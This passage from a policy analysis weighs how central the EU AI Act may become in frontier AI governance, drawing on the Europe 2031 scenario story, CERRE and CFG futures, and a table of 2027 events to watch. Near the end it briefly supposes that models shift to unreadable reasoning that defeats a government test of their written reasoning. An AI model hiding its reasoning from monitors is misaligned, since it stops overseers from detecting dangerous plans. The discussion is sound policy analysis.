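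A narrower deal on testing has some support in Britain. *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (Smout and Piper) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has called for more international cooperation to test new models. Financial regulators may find such a deal easier to accept than a general treaty, because they already share information about threats to banks.

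### What EU leaders did themselves

Von der Leyen went further than the Finnish-Norwegian call in her State of the Union address on 16 September. She called for pacing the development of frontier models and promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Five days later she signed a text without any call for a slowdown. The AI Act gives her little power to impose one, because it regulates how developers manage a model's risks and doesn't limit how fast they develop new ones.

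National leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November. They heard from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has long warned about advanced AI. But according to The Brussels Times, the plans von der Leyen described afterwards mostly concerned investment, including about €30 billion for seven large AI computing centres. The leaders agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027. The Commission can argue for a global pact before then, but without claiming that all 27 governments have agreed on the terms.

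*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global pact after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global governance with the new Congress but said it would take time. Virkkunen said the Commission was working through the G7, G20 and UN.

Congress can help the EU more through American law than through a treaty. The president negotiates treaties, and the Senate can approve one only with a two-thirds majority. Trump would first have to sign the kind of agreement he has publicly rejected, and the Democrats would then need 11 Republican votes. A federal law requiring testing and incident reports would avoid both obstacles, though Trump could still veto it.

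Some campaigners want the EU to combine enforcement with diplomacy. The newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, also describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and other organisations. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, ask the EU to fully enforce the AI Act, support Canada's board, and independently check developers' claims about computing power and test results. An international body would also need to be able to check such claims, so work on verification in Brussels would be useful even if the talks took years.

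### Whether the AI Act is a good starting point

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Virkkunen has called the AI Act a strong basis for dealing with the challenges of AI agents. The practical case for starting negotiations from the Act is that it and its Code already contain a threshold, a list of dangers, deadlines for incident reports and rules on access to models. Negotiators who started from the Finnish-Norwegian call would have to write all of these.

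Supporters of EU law sometimes overstate its status by calling it the only tested binding text. China's registration rules are also binding and are older than the EU law, though they mostly concern chatbot output. The Commission has tested its enforcement powers only by sending letters, so nobody yet knows whether its rules on access to models would hold up in a dispute with a developer.

The opposite view is that associating any text with the EU makes it harder to get accepted. The same newsletter summarises a New York Times article that describes the Act as a former blueprint that has become a "cautionary tale" because of delayed rules, small budgets and fears about competitiveness. Trump calls the existential risks of AI a "hoax", and his government has objected to the Code. Leicht warned that opponents in Washington could dismiss safety rules as a European import, and a draft that cites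 the AI Act's article numbers would make that easy.

Britain suits this role better in some ways. It has no AI Act to defend, and its AI Security Institute has already tested models that the Commission could not get. But its neutrality has limits. Britain signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November. That month its National Cyber Security Centre said that China was probably the country best equipped to carry out an AI-powered attack on British infrastructure, as Smout and Piper report. Chinese officials may see Britain as an American ally. Singapore signed the same declaration. Switzerland, which hosts the next AI summit in 2027, might look more neutral but lacks an institute the size of Britain's.

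The evidence favours a neutral convenor over the EU as host, but the choice of host matters less than what the convenor puts in the draft. Three of Burnham's four principles deal with subjects that the AI Act or its Code already addresses: human control, incident reporting and independent assessment. These ideas are also common among safety researchers, so the overlap alone does not prove European influence.

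The EU has the most to offer on incident reporting, because it has a detailed rule and some experience of where that rule fails. The Code's deadlines of 2 to 15 days could go into a G20 text almost unchanged. The Act's definition of a serious incident would need changes, because it does not clearly cover every break-in by an AI agent. If British drafters kept the deadlines and fixed the definition, they would be using European experience, though they would probably have good reason not to publicise that.

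## Scenarios in which the EU becomes more or less central

Whether the EU's influence over frontier AI grows or shrinks in the next few years will depend largely on five uncertainties. The Commission may or may not conclude a case against a developer. The US Congress may pass a binding federal AI law. Developers may come to need European customers less than Europeans need their models. The United States and China may reach their own agreement. A severe AI incident could also force governments to act before they have settled any of the other four.

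These uncertainties affect one another. A developer that badly needs European customers is more likely to cooperate with the AI Office, which makes enforcement look stronger. An incident that killed Americans would make a federal law more likely. It could also make a deal with China easier or harder, depending on whose model caused the deaths.

### The Europe 2031 scenario

The best-known attempt to think through these pressures is *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen et al., 2026), a story of about 18,000 words published on 11 June 2026. It follows a Commission official and a friend who runs a start-up in Silicon Valley. The story uses real events up to June 2026. After that, the leading AI companies are fictional: Atlas in the United States, Helios in Europe and Zimo in China. Its eight authors, who include AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, call it plausible but do not offer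 it as a prediction.

In one scenario, France and Germany back a plan in September 2026 to run all critical public-sector systems on European cloud services and AI by 2032. The Commission accuses an American developer of breaking the AI Act. The following summer, Zimo publishes an open model that is as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, and criminals use it to lock hospitals and universities out of their computers. Public bodies that have already switched to European suppliers suffer most, because their defences are weaker. The attacks ease only after the United States and China both restrict open frontier models. These restrictions leave Europe more dependent on closed American models.

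In one scenario, the newest models in 2028 start reasoning in long lists of numbers that nobody can interpret, instead of readable English. Experts want the AI Office to make developers prove that they still understand their models. But the office already has proceedings open against two American developers, and another dispute would seriously damage transatlantic relations.

In April 2029 Washington starts rationing access to American frontier models by country. Most of Europe is in a group of about a hundred countries that together may use at most 25% of each provider's capacity. Europeans alone had been using almost that much, so their share roughly halves. The Commission proposes retaliation, but too few member states vote for it. By 2031 Washington is demanding control of ASML.

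The AI Act plays only a small part in the Europe 2031 scenario. Daan Juijn, who directs research at the think tank Arq Foundation, explains the Act's weakness in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. The Act relies on American developers wanting to keep the European market, but he argues that they will have little reason to keep serving it if computing power becomes very scarce.

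The illustrative developer from the earlier sections gives an idea of how scarce it would have to be. This developer earns a margin of €1.5 billion a year in the EU, and complying worldwide costs it €145 million. Suppose it could leave Europe and earn a share *s* of that margin by selling the same computing capacity to customers elsewhere. Leaving would then be cheaper than complying if:

(1 − *s*) × 1,500 < 145, so *s* > 90%

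A moderate shortage would therefore not drive the developer out. In Europe 2031, the shortage is so severe that losing European customers does not visibly affect the laboratories' results. Even then, Atlas and its competitors privately lobby against rationing because it could close off future markets.

Events have already departed from the story. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, points out that Washington blocked foreigners from Anthropic's newest models within two days of publication, whereas nothing similar happens in the story until 2029. The Commission has moved more slowly than in the story. By early December 2026, it had not confirmed formal proceedings against any American developer.

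In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, Frederike objects that the story comes true only if a chain of assumptions about technology, economics and politics holds. The story details the harm from ignoring the danger but not the harm from acting on a false alarm. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Schaefer that it also leaves out European successes such as the Code of Practice.

In their published Q&A, Juijn and colleagues say that they support the Code and that they focused on sovereignty because a weak Europe could not reduce AI's risks. Europe 2031 credits Anton Leicht with advice that "heavily shaped the final storyline", so the story's resemblance to his argument against regulating developers from abroad is not independent support for that argument.

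### CERRE's map and CFG's five futures

In May 2026 CERRE placed governments on a map with two axes. The vertical axis measures how much control a state exerts over AI. The horizontal axis measures how concentrated the industry is, from no company having much power on the left to a few companies dominating on the right.

China is at the upper left, where the state is strong and companies have little power of their own. CERRE thinks American federal policy under Trump has moved towards the same corner. The AI Act alone would put the EU at the upper right, where a strong regulator faces strong companies. European competition law pulls the EU to the left by trying to limit the power of the largest firms.

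CERRE advises the EU to move gradually toward a scenario with moderate state control and many competing companies, in partnership with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore. It argues that these economies have more to gain from using AI widely than from trying to win the race to build it. This may be sound industrial policy, but it would make Chapter V harder to enforce. CERRE notes that states find it easier to monitor a few companies than many. The AI Office's evaluation unit is also small.

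*AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), covers five possible futures. Progress could level off (Plateau), or a few companies could pull far ahead of the rest (Big AI). The United States and China could put their rivalry before safety (Arms Race), or an incident could lead governments to cooperate (Diplomacy). In the most extreme future, AI systems fully automate their own development (Takeoff).

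From more than forty candidates, CFG's evaluators chose twenty policies that they judged would help in all five futures. One is to promote the Code of Practice as a global safety baseline. But CFG expects Europe's regulatory experience to become a strategic asset mainly in the Diplomacy future, and thinks that even there Europe would need technical capacity and investment to have much influence. The choice of policies depends on the evaluators' judgement, so it is more useful for planning than for forecasting.

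Neither CERRE nor CFG concentrates on what would happen to the EU's rules for frontier models. Five scenarios cover the main possibilities.

| Scenario | Trigger | Compliance in the EU | Developers' practice elsewhere | Other governments' rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared EU baseline | A severe incident | Stronger | Changes, as other governments ask for the same tests | Many follow the EU |
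| American law as reference | Congress passes binding duties | Easier and cheaper | Changes, mostly because of American law | Many follow the United States |
| US-China deal | Both governments fear the same danger | Much the same | Changes, because of the deal | The two powers set the agenda |
| Access for enforcement | Washington rations its best models | Mostly on paper | Hardly changes because of the EU | The EU looks like a warning |
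| Open models out of reach | An open model matches dangerous closed ones | Closed developers only | Safeguards lose much of their value | Governments turn to defence |

### EU duties become the shared baseline

Suppose AI agents from an American developer disable hospital systems in Germany, Canada and Japan, and patients die. Under the Code, the developer has to report this to the AI Office within days. The office can then demand the developer's test results and access to the model. If the office discovers that the developer had seen warning signs and carried on, governments without such powers will want to read the office's findings.

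Canada and Japan could then require the same tests and reports. Developers already prepare these for the EU, so they would probably prefer that both countries copy the European rules rather than write new ones. Once several large economies required the same evidence, the G20 could adopt the common parts as a minimum. The EU would become more relevant in all three senses, although after a few years it would be hard to separate its influence on developers from Canada's or Japan's.

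Some of the conditions for this scenario exist. Most large American developers have signed the Code, and leaders from 20 countries and the EU have called for mandatory testing and shared incident reports. CFG's Diplomacy begins similarly, with an incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk.

The aftermath of the attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence that a serious incident would not by itself lead other governments to follow the EU. The US government responded to that summer's incidents with a voluntary accord, and members of Congress kept drawing on Californian law. Even after a worse incident, other governments would have little reason to follow the EU unless the AI Office had found out something they needed to know. The EU's role would also depend on the type of incident, because the Act's exemption for research and testing might cover a model that had never left its developer's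 laboratory.

Even an agreement might not last. CFG warns that cooperation could turn into an unstable pause, with some developers carrying on in secret.

### An American law becomes the reference

Hearings in the new Congress, or an accident in the United States, could persuade enough Republicans to support binding duties. Developers would then organise their testing around the American auditor, because failing that audit could shut them out of their home market. Other governments might copy the American law, since it would already apply to the companies that make most of the models used in their countries.

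The EU would get compliance more easily but less credit for it, except on subjects that the leading bills leave out, such as copyright.

CERRE recalls that the Biden administration moved closer to the EU's position on AI, which gave AI safety efforts more weight and credibility. A new US federal law could do the same, but this time the EU would be supporting an American standard.

The Democratic victory in November 2026 and the FRONTIER Act's bipartisan sponsorship make this scenario more plausible than it was a year ago. But Trump can veto a bill, and in early December lawmakers had not agreed on its core provisions. Public anger may not be enough to bring the scenario about. In *Europe 2031*, most Americans have turned against AI by the 2028 election, yet the new president offers only stopgap measures because he fears losing the race with China.

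### Washington and Beijing agree without Europe

The United States and China could make a deal without signing a treaty. In the story, they announce limits on open frontier models at the same time in June 2027, with Washington citing national security and Beijing citing social stability. The official's colleagues in Brussels are relieved that the ransomware attacks will slow down, but few of them consider how much more dependent Europe has become.

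After a real incident, American and Chinese officials could similarly use their new channel to compare what they know, then tell their own developers to test for a particular danger or hold back a type of model. If CERRE is right that both governments now try to steer their AI industries directly, they might not wait for legislation.

The AI Act would still apply in Europe, but if the United States and China stopped a dangerous model before release, the AI Office would have nothing to evaluate. If they approved a model, the Commission would need strong evidence of its own to restrict it. Other governments would focus more on the two countries that had made the decision.

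The regular dialogue, the incident channel and the reported understanding on military AI are evidence for this scenario, while the disputes over chips and trade are evidence against it. In the story, too, relations deteriorate again within a year of the limits on open models.

Europe might still help verify such a deal, because neither power would trust the other's inspectors. CFG wants Europe to develop tools for this, including tamper-evident logs and ways to track AI hardware, and to act as an international broker in offering them. Since the EU joined Pax Silica, though, Beijing has had less reason to see it as neutral.

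### Europe trades enforcement for access

In one scenario, American agencies and companies get each new frontier model immediately, while Europeans wait six months. European companies complain that their competitors have better tools and that hackers will soon have them too. The US government then offers earlier access if the AI Office closes its cases and stops asking for model parameters.

The Commission could agree without amending the AI Act, by accepting modest commitments from developers and sending fewer requests. Outsiders would struggle to tell this from an ordinary settlement, at least at first. The rules would remain legally binding but have little effect in Europe and even less elsewhere. Governments that were thinking of copying them would see that even the EU could not bear the consequences of enforcing them.

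Washington has already used some of the means it would need. The order against Fable 5 cut off foreigners' access for 18 days. In its account of real events, Europe 2031 says that the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to 70 more organisations, many of them European. It also describes an executive order under which developers voluntarily let the government examine frontier models up to 30 days before release and have a say over which "trusted partners" may use them early.

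There are also signs of the bargain itself. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a passage saying that American diplomats in Brussels have called for suspending the AI Act's implementation. Frederike reports that European discussions in closed-door meetings moved within weeks from achieving sovereignty to getting frontier models "no matter the cost". If European leaders come to think that way, they may well offer weaker enforcement as part of a deal for access.

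However, Washington lifted the Fable 5 order, and there is no general system of rationing. Ballesteros, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, cites reporting that the order was a fast way to force a wider pause and was not simply aimed at Europe. She suggests that public contracts should guarantee continued access, provide a fallback if a service disappears and impose real penalties for withdrawing it. Penalties might compensate a hospital for losing a model, but they would not restore its access.

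Juijn and colleagues would rather make rationing riskier for Washington by having American companies build data centres in Europe. Juijn told Schaefer that in the worst case Europe could cut off their power. Frederike works out what this would take. The story's authors want Europe to host 15% of the world's AI computing power by 2031, which would mean 55 gigawatts, compared with about 2 today. Running all year, that would use:

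55 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 480 TWh

That is more electricity than Germany used in all of 2024. Much of the capacity would also run American models, so Europe would have spent heavily to become what Frederike calls "a very well-equipped tenant". Zach Meyers, CERRE's research director, told Schaefer that spending public money on such partnerships would create a false sense of security.

### Open models spread beyond regulators' reach

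In one scenario, a laboratory publishes an open model that can do what the most dangerous closed models could do a few months earlier, and nobody can take back the copies. Developers of closed models then question keeping filters that annoy customers when anyone can avoid them by switching to the open model. Political support for the European rules could weaken, even among people who think the danger is real.

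Safeguards on closed models would still buy some time. Europe 2031 puts DeepSeek's V4 at least six months behind the American frontier in mid-2026.

The gap could close if progress at the frontier slowed. In its Plateau scenario, CFG expects open models to spread widely and sees misuse as the main risk. CERRE describes a related possibility in which AI becomes a cheap, interchangeable product, and notes that Hugging Face already offers thousands of models.

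Cost is the main reason to doubt this scenario. CFG cites an estimate that the cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Few companies could spend that much on a model and then give it away. Governments might also restrict open models, as they do in the story.

To limit the damage, CFG recommends AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure and research into open models that are harder to misuse.

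### How the scenarios combine

One scenario can lead to another. In the story, an open model causes a wave of attacks, which leads Washington and Beijing to restrict such models. Europeans then depend more on closed American models, so they suffer more when Washington later rations them. Rationing could also come first, and European companies might then switch to Chinese open models. Washington would have less to offer Brussels in return for weaker enforcement, but Brussels would be able to enforce its rules against fewer developers.

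In a more hopeful scenario, an incident leads Congress to pass an AI bill, American auditors borrow parts of the Code, and the G20 adopts whatever American and European law have in common. European ideas would then spread, but the AI Office would become less important.

The EU could also become more central while AI became more dangerous. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the EU's rules would become more prominent, but developers would face fewer duties overall. If Washington and Beijing agreed to test open models before release, Europeans would be safer, but the EU would have less influence.

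Even a worldwide baseline taken from the Code could be weak. Governments that copied the current Code would, like the EU, let developers set their own risk limits. Agreed tests can also go out of date. Suppose governments decided to look for dangerous plans by reading a model's written reasoning, and developers then switched to reasoning that people can't read, as happens in the story. The AI Office could drop the useless test fairly quickly, but twenty governments would first have to agree on a replacement.

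Several events in 2027 should make some of these scenarios look more likely than others. The first decision against a developer will probably be the most informative about the EU itself.

| Date | Event | What to look for | Scenario it would support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No date set; formal proceedings possible by January 2027 | First AI Office decision against a developer | Safeguards that the developer adopts and other governments ask for | Shared EU baseline |
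| | | Weak commitments soon after American threats | Access for enforcement |
| From January 2027 | New US Congress | Binding audits and incident reports, with votes from both parties | American law as reference |
| 10 January 2027 | US-China trade truce ends | An extension, together with joint work on testing | US-China deal |
| 5 February 2027 | EU leaders discuss AI | Support for a global pact and for full enforcement | Shared EU baseline |
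| | | Promises of access to American models, with silence on enforcement | Access for enforcement |
| 2 August 2027 | EU duties begin for older models, including DeepSeek's R1 | Developers of open models ignore the deadline without consequence | Open models out of reach |
| 27–28 November 2027 | G20 summit in Manchester | Incident deadlines and tests close to the Code's | Shared EU baseline |
| | | Definitions and audits taken from a new federal law | American law as reference |
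| | | General principles, after Washington and Beijing have settled the details | US-China deal |
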